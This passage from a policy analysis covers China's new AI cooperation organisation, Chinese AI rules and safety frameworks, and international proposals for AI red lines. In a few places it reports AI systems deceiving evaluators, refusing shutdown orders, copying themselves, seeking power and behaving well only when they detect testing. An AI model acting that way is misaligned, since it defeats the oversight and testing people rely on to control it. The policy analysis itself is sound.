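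The Council can take decisions with few votes. It can meet when two-thirds of its members are present, and a decision needs two-thirds of those voting. With the 29 original signatories as members, 20 states could meet and 14 votes would carry a decision if all of them voted. Magliveras gives a figure of 13, and calculates that one vote would be enough in an organisation of three members with two present, but both figures hold only if one of the members present abstains. He is still right to worry that a Council of three could take decisions in the name of a "world" organisation.

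WAICO's funding will come first from its members, who will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. There are ten classes, plus a lower one for the least developed countries. The Council may also accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals if they do not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI company could therefore help fund the organisation that aligns the standards for its products, if the Council decided that the contribution would not distort those purposes.

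WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects. This is convenient for an organisation made up mostly of developing countries, but it would create a conflict of interest if WAICO ever gained the power to restrict AI, because part of the Secretariat's funding would depend on the spread of the technology it had to restrain.

### No power to bind or to inspect

The summaries describe no authority for the Council to impose rules of conduct on members, send inspectors or punish breaches. The only clear obligation they describe is that a state that leaves must still pay the contributions it owes.

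Magliveras suggests that WAICO might produce "hard law" on AI, in the form of binding principles and guidelines, without another treaty. Some organisations can do this. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and governments that do not follow one must report how their own rules differ. But the Chicago Convention of 1944 gives the Council that power, and Magliveras does not point to any similar grant in the WAICO agreement. He also imagines the UN's Scientific Panel drafting a legal instrument with WAICO's work as a cornerstone, although the Panel's mandate is non-prescriptive.

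The Council could still adopt voluntary guidelines for members, and it could draft a separate treaty for states to sign, which would bind only those that ratified it. Under Articles 5 and 6, the Council may also set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a group on model testing without amending the agreement.

The treaty was slow to gain full legal force. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reported that China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had announced by early November 2026 that China was the first state to ratify it. Later that month, Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree accepting the treaty, according to the Russian state news channel Vesti (2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) gives 26 November as the date on which both the treaty and the decree took effect. That date may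 apply only to the decree, because Article 15 requires a third ratification and neither Russian outlet names a third state.

After the signing, SESEC noted that WAICO was still settling its leadership. By mid-November, the members' representatives had already gathered in Beijing for what Tehran Times calls WAICO's first summit, though the Iranian speakers it quotes were officials rather than leaders. At the meeting, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and said some other members liked the idea.

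### Who signed, and who stayed out

Eight more states signed at the end of July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026): Dominica on the 30th, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on the 31st. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes several of these signings. The eight brought the total to 37 signatories, and by November Guo counted 38 founding members.

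SESEC's list of the first 37 states places sixteen in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The 37 include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. They account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, according to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites, and much of that is in China and Russia.

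Their share of advanced AI is far smaller. According to the UN Scientific Panel, all countries other than the United States and China, including those outside WAICO, together have about 10 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. No G7 country or EU member had signed when The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* appeared in the autumn. SESEC's list also omits South Korea, India, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates need American licences for the American chips in the large data centres they are building, which may have made them cautious.

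Any scheme to verify a capability limit by tracking chips would need the cooperation of places like Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Taiwan could not join WAICO, because membership is for states and China does not regard it as one. The Netherlands has stayed out along with the rest of the EU. Only a few WAICO members could contribute as much to such a scheme. Apart from China, the best placed is probably Malaysia, which packages chips and hosts a fast-growing cluster of data centres.

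Many governments were interested but not ready to sign. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the next day, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand is not on the list, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the conference about using AI against online fraud.

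India's absence weakens a Russian analyst's idea, reported by Magliveras, that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran belong to both, and BRICS leaders issued their own statement on AI governance in 2025. But India, Egypt and the Emirates, which are also BRICS members, did not sign up to WAICO.

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

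Xi opened the Shanghai conference by calling WAICO a response to the Global South and an "important milestone in the history of AI development", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He made his appeal for measures to prevent a loss of human control in the same speech. According to Caixin Global's machine-generated summary of its own article, he promised to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" through better laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines.

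China would do these things at home. Xi treated loss of control over AI as a danger to everyone, but in the available accounts he gave WAICO no part in preventing it. He may have thought that a new organisation should not begin with its hardest subject. Leaving prevention to each government also best protects sovereignty, because each then judges for itself whether its developers have kept control.

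Xi was more pointed about security, warning against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which The Business Times takes as a clear rebuke of American policy. La Verità links the speech to American limits on advanced chip exports, and quotes Xi's wish for AI to be a "symphony" of international cooperation instead of one country's solo effort. The complaint is fair to the extent that chip rules affect hospitals and universities as well as armies. American officials could reply that China's own 2015 national security law extends to culture, the seabed and outer space.

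China could use the warning to object to a capability limit if the limit came from Washington and American officials justified it by American security. The warning would carry less weight against a limit based on a danger that both countries face. According to Caixin Global's summary, Xi himself spoke of "common security". Loss of control over AI is a good example of what that could mean, since a system that no one controls would first threaten the country that developed it.

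The most concrete promise was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If China spread them evenly over the 134 members of the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight places a year. That is modest for a national school system, but it would make a real difference to a regulator with a staff of ten. Caixin Global also lists cooperation centres with regional groups such as ASEAN, the African Union and the Arab League, and Mazu, a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, in 30 countries.

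The content of the training will matter more for capability limits than the number of trainees. Learning to run a Chinese model in a hospital doesn't teach an official to judge whether the next model could help someone make a pathogen. If even 500 of the 5,000 trainees took a short course on evaluating models, poorer countries would have people who could question a test report from Shanghai or San Francisco. None of the accounts specifies the curriculum.

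### An independent organisation and the "main channel"

In the Initiative, China supported talks on an AI institution within the UN framework, but WAICO is outside the UN system. China has also criticised Western governments for making rules in small groups, so critics can fairly ask why it founded a group of its own.

Chinese officials answer that WAICO supports the UN. According to SESEC, one of WAICO's three priorities is to help the UN play a better role, including by implementing the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals. The agreement lists convergence with UN work among WAICO's functions, and Klerk.ru describes the UN as its central platform. Any state may apply to join WAICO, which is not true of the G7. But the Council has to approve each application, and nobody yet knows how it would treat one from the United States.

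Guterres supported this view. He attended the signing, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, Xinhua reported. He added that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table. That sounds like approval of WAICO, but about four-fifths of UN member states are outside it, so it does not meet the standard he set.

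According to Caixin Global's summary, the rest of Guterres's speech was more demanding than the agreement. He praised China's open-source models and asked for affordable computing power. He also wanted mutually recognised standards, grounded in international law, for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. A liability standard would mean that somebody pays when a model causes harm, and no Chinese proposal on global AI governance had gone that far. He plainly hoped that the new organisation would work on safety as well as access. His endorsement carries no legal weight, and the General Assembly had the authority to decide whether the UN needed such a body.

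An organisation founded outside the UN can join it later. In 1951 the United States and its allies set up a body to resettle people displaced in Europe, and kept it out of the UN partly so that communist governments would have no say. It grew into the International Organization for Migration, which joined the UN system in 2016, the same year China joined the organisation. WAICO could likewise conclude an agreement with the UN once it has more members. For now, independence lets China and its partners act without a vote at the UN, where the United States opposes any work on AI governance.

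Magliveras is unsympathetic to the UN's claim to priority. He thinks that AI needs global regulation and that the UN should have provided it, but that none of its initiatives can lead to binding law and newcomers will naturally try to take over the role. He also reports a suggestion from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, that China will use WAICO's output to influence talks at the UN. From Beijing's point of view, WAICO would then complement the UN's central role, because members would agree on a text in Shanghai and support it as a bloc in the General Assembly, where they would start with 38 votes.

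### Influence, standards and the members' own reasons

Many outside observers see WAICO as a bid for Chinese influence over AI standards. SESEC calls it an attempt to shape an "alternative governance architecture" and compares its pattern to the Belt and Road. SESEC also describes WAICO as a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or will lead members to adopt Chinese standards in practice.

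As the Business Times article points out, this kind of influence does not require the power to command. China trains a ministry's staff, and the matching service then introduces the ministry to suppliers. Chinese companies are the most numerous of these suppliers and often the cheapest. The member country's engineers write their procurement rules around the systems they have bought, and members' rules are already similar when the Council sets out to align technical standards. The members can then take the result to ISO, where each national body has one vote. Every step is voluntary and gives the member something it wanted.

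The members' statements support this. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China, according to Caixin Global. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, expects balanced rules that take account of countries still building their digital capacity. Six of the RCC's members signed.

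Iran has been under American sanctions for decades and wants affordable access to chips and models without discrimination. Its foreign ministry's representative in Beijing condemned unilateral coercive measures and called for action against military AI. He blamed the use of military AI by the United States and Israel for the deaths of 168 pupils at an Iranian school. WAICO cannot address military AI as long as Article 3 limits it to civilian AI.

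Chinese scholars interpret the same facts more favorably. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) says that WAICO strengthens the voice of the Global South. This has some merit, since few developing countries had taken part in earlier initiatives on AI governance. Several signatories also keep ties with the West. Indonesia and Brazil have both applied to join the OECD, and neither has to choose between Chinese training and Western investment. The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence of how many governments would follow China on a disputed question.

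The United States launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, at the end of 2025 to secure the supply chains on which AI depends, and the European Commission has signed up on behalf of the whole EU. China has also invited the Commission to join WAICO, according to a Brussels report relayed by the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo (2026) in October. WAICO's agreement is open to states, so the EU might have to settle for the observer status that WAICO's Council can grant to other organisations. The EU already has a law that imposes duties on the developers of the most capable models, so even as an observer it would bring experience that WAICO lacks. Magliveras doubts that Europeans will be interested, because they already have this law.

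### Could WAICO adopt a capability limit?

Suppose a member proposed a rule against releasing any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The Council would have the authority to discuss it, since joint action on AI risks is one of WAICO's purposes, and could ask a working group to define a test for this ability. Unlike the UN's Dialogue, WAICO also has a procedure for adopting a guideline over a government's objection. If all 38 signatories had ratified and voted, 26 votes would be enough.

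A later treaty could also use WAICO's benefits as an incentive, by reserving advanced training, shared computing power or access to strong models for members that apply the rule and let others check that they do. Most members would find these terms favourable, as they have no prospect of building the forbidden systems and would suffer from their misuse. Their participation would have some value for the rest of the world too, because a company that wanted to escape an American or Chinese limit might look for a data centre in a country without one. WAICO's members could agree to report large computing centres on their territory.

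Such a limit would fall almost entirely on China, because few developers in the other 37 member states could build a model near the threshold. The Council would in effect be voting on what Chinese companies may do, while American companies would remain unrestricted. A ceiling that bound only one of the two countries would benefit laboratories in the other. No Chinese government is likely to accept that, and the other members have little reason to press for it because they want access to Chinese models.

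The governments of China and the United States began a dialogue on AI in the autumn of 2026. If they first agreed on a limit between themselves, China would then have a reason to bring in the other members of WAICO, and the organisation would give it a ready forum for doing so. American officials might dislike leaving that task to an organisation in Shanghai, but they have refused to do it through the UN.

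WAICO's functions would still conflict with a binding limit on AI capabilities. Members joined to get more AI, and the agreement commits the organisation to an open-source ecosystem, whereas a rule on dangerous models would have to stop some releases. The one-year notice period for withdrawal is a lesser problem. A state could leave to build a forbidden system, but the others would have a year's notice, which is a long time in AI development.

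Guidelines are a more likely product, since Ma promised them at the outset and they need no ratification. They could describe how to test models for dangerous abilities and recommend that developers hold back any model that fails. Most members have few AI regulators and would probably start from an existing set of rules instead of writing their own. Those would most likely be the rules China already applies to its own developers, since the organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai and China is the only member with a large AI industry.

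## China's own AI rules and its safety framework

China has regulated AI since 2022, in more detail than most governments, and WAICO's members would find plenty to borrow from its rules. The binding rules deal almost entirely with what AI systems produce and how companies offer them to the public. None of them prohibits building or releasing a model because of what it can do. Dangerous capabilities appear mainly in a safety framework that has no legal force.

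### Five binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises the country's internet, wrote or co-wrote four of the five main rules. The legislature passed the other, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law.

| Rule | In force | Main requirement | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | March 2022 | Services able to sway public opinion file details of their algorithms within ten working days of launch | Content and use |
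| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Public services keep out forbidden content and train on lawful data; those able to sway opinion pass a security assessment | Mostly content |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated material | Content |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | The state supports AI research and improves ethics rules and risk monitoring | Nothing directly |
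| Human-like AI services | July 2026 | Companies protect users of AI companions from dependence and harm | Use |

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Carnegie Endowment researchers Sheehan and Singer (2025) identify control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for these rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

The generative AI measures are the strictest of the five because they take effect before release. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after officials had approved it. In February 2024 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that works under CAC, published a test for these pre-release assessments. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions covering 31 risks, the first of which is subversion of the state, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

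China already requires a model to pass a test before the public can use it, but a model could pass and still be able to break into a power company's network. The measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model of any strength and use it internally without filing anything under them.

China's first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, concentrate on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. One of them, on training data, began as a 2024 draft from China's market and standards regulators, SAMR and SAC, titled *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*.

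CAC's December 2025 draft rules for human-like services called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a human to take over when a user threatened suicide. They also called for a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Chinese regulators are evidently comfortable with numerical thresholds, but this one is based on the number of users, not the model's capabilities. The clause in the Cybersecurity Law adds the least. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers.

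### The legal status of the safety framework

Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, a CAC official named Gao Lin proposed using it as a guide for Chinese standards, as SESEC reported at the time. Ten months later, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), whose first paragraph gives its purpose as "to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative". Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026.

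None of the three is law, so a company that ignores the framework breaks no rule. DataGuidance's *China*, a legal overview, describes version 1.0 as neither a mandatory regulation nor a national standard. CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The framework's influence comes through the standards that officials derive from it. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the American standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its framework into technical standards and regulation much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the labelling standards on the list were in effect by the following autumn. Alibaba and Huawei, among others, contributed to version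 2.0, so they have already had a say in later standards that they would have to follow.

The committee also carried over the Initiative's complaints about the United States. Version 1.0 lists "unilateral coercive measures, such as technology barriers and export restrictions" among AI's inherent risks, alongside biased data and false answers. The Korean OhmyNews commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* calls a similar clause the most notable in version 3.0, though the idea was already two years old. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, a Chinese promise to reduce the risks in the framework could include opposing American chip controls.

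### Loss of control and weapons

Version 1.0 lists loss of control last among its risks, in a group called "ethical risks". TC260 describes an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries "to seize control from humans". Under the matching countermeasures, developers should filter their data to prevent discrimination, and systems in key sectors should have emergency controls, but neither measure would do much about a model copying itself to other computers.

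Version 2.0 treats loss of control more seriously. It has a new principle on preventing it and an appendix on trustworthy AI, which calls for a system that leaves humans "the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*) and wrote on CAC's website that the framework should protect humanity's long-term survival.

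In 2024 and 2025, TC260 described the danger as a future one. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes part of it as already present. It says that AI already shows a tendency to improve itself recursively, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction go beyond what they can foresee and control. According to OhmyNews, the new version also discusses models that deceived their evaluators and refused orders to shut down.

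The committee has worried since 2024 that AI lets non-experts design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In version 2.0 it adds that models may learn the basics from their ordinary training data, and that document search tools can supply more. In both versions it asks developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training. This is the closest the framework comes to a capability limit, because it aims to restrict what the model can do rather than what users ask of it. But the advice concerns training data, and a developer could follow it without checking whether the finished model could still explain how to make a nerve agent.

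Open-weight models widen the gap. TC260 warns in version 2.0 of its framework that they make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but it proposes only stronger assessment of flaws that pass from one model to the next. Sheehan and Singer find this remedy unsatisfying. Someone who downloads a model can also train it on the weapons data that its developer left out.

It is uncertain how far these concerns have spread beyond the committee. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The committee's vocabulary has at least reached Xi, who distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", two of the framework's three categories, when he spoke of loss of control in July 2026. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*,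 a Stanford discussion of the speech, thought this wording might reflect concern about flaws in model design, but doubted that China's leaders mean the same thing by alignment as foreign safety researchers do.

### Five grades, and what a developer does about them

Version 2.0 introduced a scale of risk, which the Initiative had called for without naming any levels. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on what the system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it.

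Only the second of these concerns capability. A mediocre model that runs hospital equipment across a province could get a higher risk grade than a far more capable one that twenty engineers use in a laboratory, even though the second may be more dangerous if stolen. This weighting makes sense for hospital regulators, who are supposed to adapt the scale to their own field. It would suit an international capability limit less well, because parties to a treaty would need to know what a model can do before anyone has decided how to use it. The framework is also not law, so even a grade of "extremely serious" does not by itself stop a release.

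Developers' obligations depend heavily on the kind of problem they find. Under the generative AI measures, a company whose chatbot produces illegal content must promptly stop it, correct the model through retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. The framework offers recommendations for dangerous abilities. Version 1.0 recommends that developers test regularly, write up safety issues with a plan for improvement, and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. It also recommends that companies running AI services promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 adds more than 30 measures across a system's life, including rollback during development and logs once the system is in use.

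Rollback and kill switches work on a company's own servers but not on downloaded copies. The advice also leaves a developer free to continue training a model after finding a dangerous ability partway through. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but Concordia AI notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks.

### Is there a capability threshold?

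In version 1.0 of its safety framework, released in 2024, TC260 proposed that officials register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and require protection throughout the systems' life, from design onwards. The committee gave no figure for the threshold. Registration would not prohibit any system, but the state would learn who was building the most powerful ones, which is the first information an inspector would ask for when checking compliance with a capability limit.

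A draft AI law that Chinese legal scholars published the same year similarly included special duties for foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use, but it did not specify the level either. Experts had produced further drafts by October 2026, according to the listing in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Scholars' drafts have no official standing, and the legislative plans of 2025 gave no sign of urgency about passing an AI law.

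Official work in 2026 concentrates on AI agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in May, CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and gives users final authority over decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, expects to be the first of its kind. Version 3.0 has an appendix on agent safety too. OhmyNews compares the appendix's approach to personnel management: each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its riskier actions, and its credentials expire when it is taken out of service.

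These provisions govern how an agent behaves in operation. They do not prohibit building agents above a given level of capability, and no Chinese standard or law from 2026 is known to do so. The mandatory standard could still matter a great deal, because it would make some of the framework's advice on control binding, and drafters could later add a capability test.

In August 2026 the Beijing developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of the model's cyberattack capabilities, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The model had found flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the weights once they were public. The delay was in effect a small-scale capability rule, with a private company choosing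 the threshold and the length of the wait.

### Could China enforce an international limit quickly?

China already has much of what it would need to enforce a binding limit on AI capabilities. CAC had 346 generative AI services on its register by the end of March 2025, and it can keep a chatbot from the public until the developer has fixed it. Few companies in China can train a frontier model, and all of them need the government's goodwill. If Xi signed a treaty against models that can break into well-defended networks, CAC could add a hacking test to the security assessment and refuse to register any model that failed. Congress could take years to pass an equivalent law, and companies could challenge it in court. China's close regulation of AI services offered to the public is therefore good reason to expect that it could enforce a limit on them quickly.

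The assessment is a weaker basis for the other parts of a capability limit. It applies when a company offers a service to the public, whereas a ban on building or training dangerous models has to apply inside the laboratory. To enforce such a ban, CAC would need new legal authority and staff who could recognise a dangerous training run. Its experience with forbidden content is of limited help, because officials can recognise a forbidden answer about Tiananmen by reading it, but they cannot tell from a conversation whether a model could take over a power grid. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one.

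Officials might also hesitate to use their powers. The draft generative AI measures of April 2023 gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, but CAC dropped the deadline from the final version that July. It relaxed a rule about political content, the subject it cares about most, to spare an industry that was trying to catch up with OpenAI. A ceiling on capability would hurt that industry far more than the deadline. In version 3.0, TC260 still calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), in the same sentence that gives development and security equal weight.

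CAC can act fast because it has wide discretion and faces little challenge from courts or newspapers, but the same discretion would let it exempt a military laboratory or a favoured company without outsiders noticing. Strong domestic enforcement therefore makes it easier for China to comply with a treaty, but not for other governments to verify that it has. The Standard notes that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, as the American developer Anthropic has advocated. China relies instead on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

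### Would China rather decide for itself?

One principle in version 1.0 of TC260's framework is to "effectively safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests", and OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 includes respect for sovereignty, and the right not to be forced to take sides, in its standard for trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 is mainly addressed to Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers and is not a step toward any specific international agreement. They note that CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before leaders met at the UN General Assembly. Geopolitechs expects CAC to keep to its own regulatory system while WAICO represents China abroad. In October 2026 China also introduced new export controls on AI, although Concordia AI does not expect them to end the release of open weights. These controls are a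 national decision about what may leave the country, much like the American controls that Chinese diplomats condemn.

Yet the same documents also call for international rules. TC260 supports an AI institution within the UN framework in version 1.0, and in version 2.0 it calls for global rules through the UN, the G20 and other forums. The day after version 3.0 came out, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun mentioned it in a statement in which he also said that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, has proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier AI. These appeals are vague about what the rules would forbid, but they suggest that the Chinese government is willing to make some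 decisions with other countries.

A state's domestic regulation is weak evidence of what it wants internationally, because almost every government starts with its own law, which it can pass without other states' agreement. The European Union regulated the most capable models at home, and nobody infers from this that it opposes a treaty.

China has no capability limit even at home, where sovereignty is no obstacle. If Beijing wanted such limits but insisted on setting them itself, it could have put a number on the threshold that TC260 proposed in 2024. It may have held back because it puts development first, because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger reliably, or because a purely Chinese ceiling, like one adopted through WAICO, would not apply to American companies. The last explanation is more hopeful for a treaty, since a government with that concern could still accept a ceiling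 that applied to both countries' companies.

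## Calls for AI red lines and the talks between China and the United States

Since 2024, Chinese and Western scientists have proposed limits that would bind AI laboratories in both China and the United States, and in 2025 campaigners took the idea to the United Nations. The Chinese government has neither accepted these proposals nor publicly rejected them. It has been more willing to negotiate directly with the United States. The two governments have agreed on one narrow rule about nuclear weapons and on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the American side says they also have an understanding on military AI.

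### Five red lines from Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings of senior scientists from China and the West. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, started them in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu. Five had taken place by 2026, the latest in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

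At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five red lines, which are behaviours, capabilities or uses of AI that governments should prohibit for everyone. Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among those who signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Chinese official texts now mention something close to each of these red lines.

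| Red line | What it would forbid | Nearest official Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | TC260's safety framework treats both as risks |
| Power-seeking | A system that acts to increase its own power unduly | The framework's first version warns of AI that tries "to seize control from humans" |
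| Weapons | A system that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction | The framework asks developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out seriously damaging attacks by itself | The foreign ministry wants no country to sabotage another's critical infrastructure |
| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four | The framework's third version discusses models that deceived their evaluators |

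Unlike the Chinese texts, the scientists' list would ban models because of these dangers. A system *able* to copy itself or carry out a major cyberattack would be illegal even if it never did either, so these red lines are capability limits in the strict sense.

The scientists also proposed ways to enforce their list. Governments would register models and training runs above a threshold, international auditors would check each country's rules, and access to world markets would depend on the result. Six months later TC260 suggested a similar register for China. That may be a coincidence, because registration is an obvious first step for any regulator.

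In Venice in September 2024, the group went further, proposing that developers be required to show their own government that a system will not cross the red lines. An international body would in time set standards for verifying that governments enforce this requirement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also suggests "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards". The proposal therefore has all four parts of a binding capability limit, at least in outline. Chinese diplomats would find the penalty, restricted market access, the hardest part to defend at home after years of objecting to American trade restrictions.

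The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and ended the day before China published its Action Plan. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the meeting was about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The scientists again wanted red lines that governments could verify. But they now emphasized how a system behaves, and proposed considering whether it is inclined to do something dangerous as well as whether it is able to.

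Because the red lines limit what a model does rather than what it is able to do, they are easier for governments to accept, but compliance is harder to test. A developer could keep a model capable of attacking a power grid, provided that it reliably refuses to. Yet a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, and anyone who obtains the weights can train the refusals away. A limit on ability avoids both problems, though it places a greater burden on the developer.

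### Polite interest and a missing signature

The scientists presented their five red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the Beijing meeting. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' own account. It does not name the officials, and organisers have an interest in reporting a warm reception. Still, the officials' attendance suggests that the Chinese government did not dismiss the idea of red lines as a foreign plot.

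At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Brian Tse spoke of "an urgent need to broker consensus" on international red lines, in a speech that Concordia AI published. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union then signed a statement promising to work on shared thresholds for severe risks from the most capable models. China took part in the summit but did not sign. It had signed the vaguer Bletchley declaration six months earlier, so the mention of thresholds may have been the obstacle, though Beijing gave no public reason.

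In Seoul, one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), joined American and European developers in promising to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. It acted in the spirit of that voluntary promise two years later, when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) write that Chinese leaders have signalled concern about AI safety, but that their immediate priority is innovation that stimulates the economy. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions, represents the country among the world's AI safety institutes. The researchers conclude that the government backs it mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. These aims would explain why officials welcome foreign scientists but avoid signing any agreement that sets a threshold.

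### The Global Call of September 2025

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and ten Nobel laureates. Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, was among the Chinese supporters. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to provide for their enforcement.

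The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments. The organisers' examples included AI that copies itself, AI in charge of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and social scoring. This range helped to attract supporters with different concerns, but it would be a poor starting point for talks with Beijing. Chinese diplomats could discuss self-copying without embarrassment, but a ban on mass surveillance would affect how the Chinese state polices its own citizens, and they would call it interference.

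The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that helped to launch the Call, has since tried to narrow the list. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, and cyberattack capabilities. China's rules on AI companions already cover some of the risks in manipulation and children's safety, and Xi himself has raised loss of control. Limits on cyberattack capabilities are the hardest for any government with a cyber command to accept.

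No Chinese official is known to have responded publicly to the Call, a petition from private individuals that governments were free to ignore. The Chinese government has therefore never said which of the proposed red lines it could accept. Governments were still far from an agreement as the deadline approached in December 2026.

### What the two governments told the Security Council

The United States answered within two days, at a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He wanted each nation to keep its independence and sovereignty. Ma Zhaoxu, China's deputy foreign minister, supported a central role for the UN and asked for an open, non-discriminatory environment for technology, a familiar complaint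 about chip controls.

Neither speaker proposed a limit on AI capabilities. China wanted the UN to govern AI but did not say what the UN should forbid. That position is easy to hold while the United States is certain to object to UN governance.

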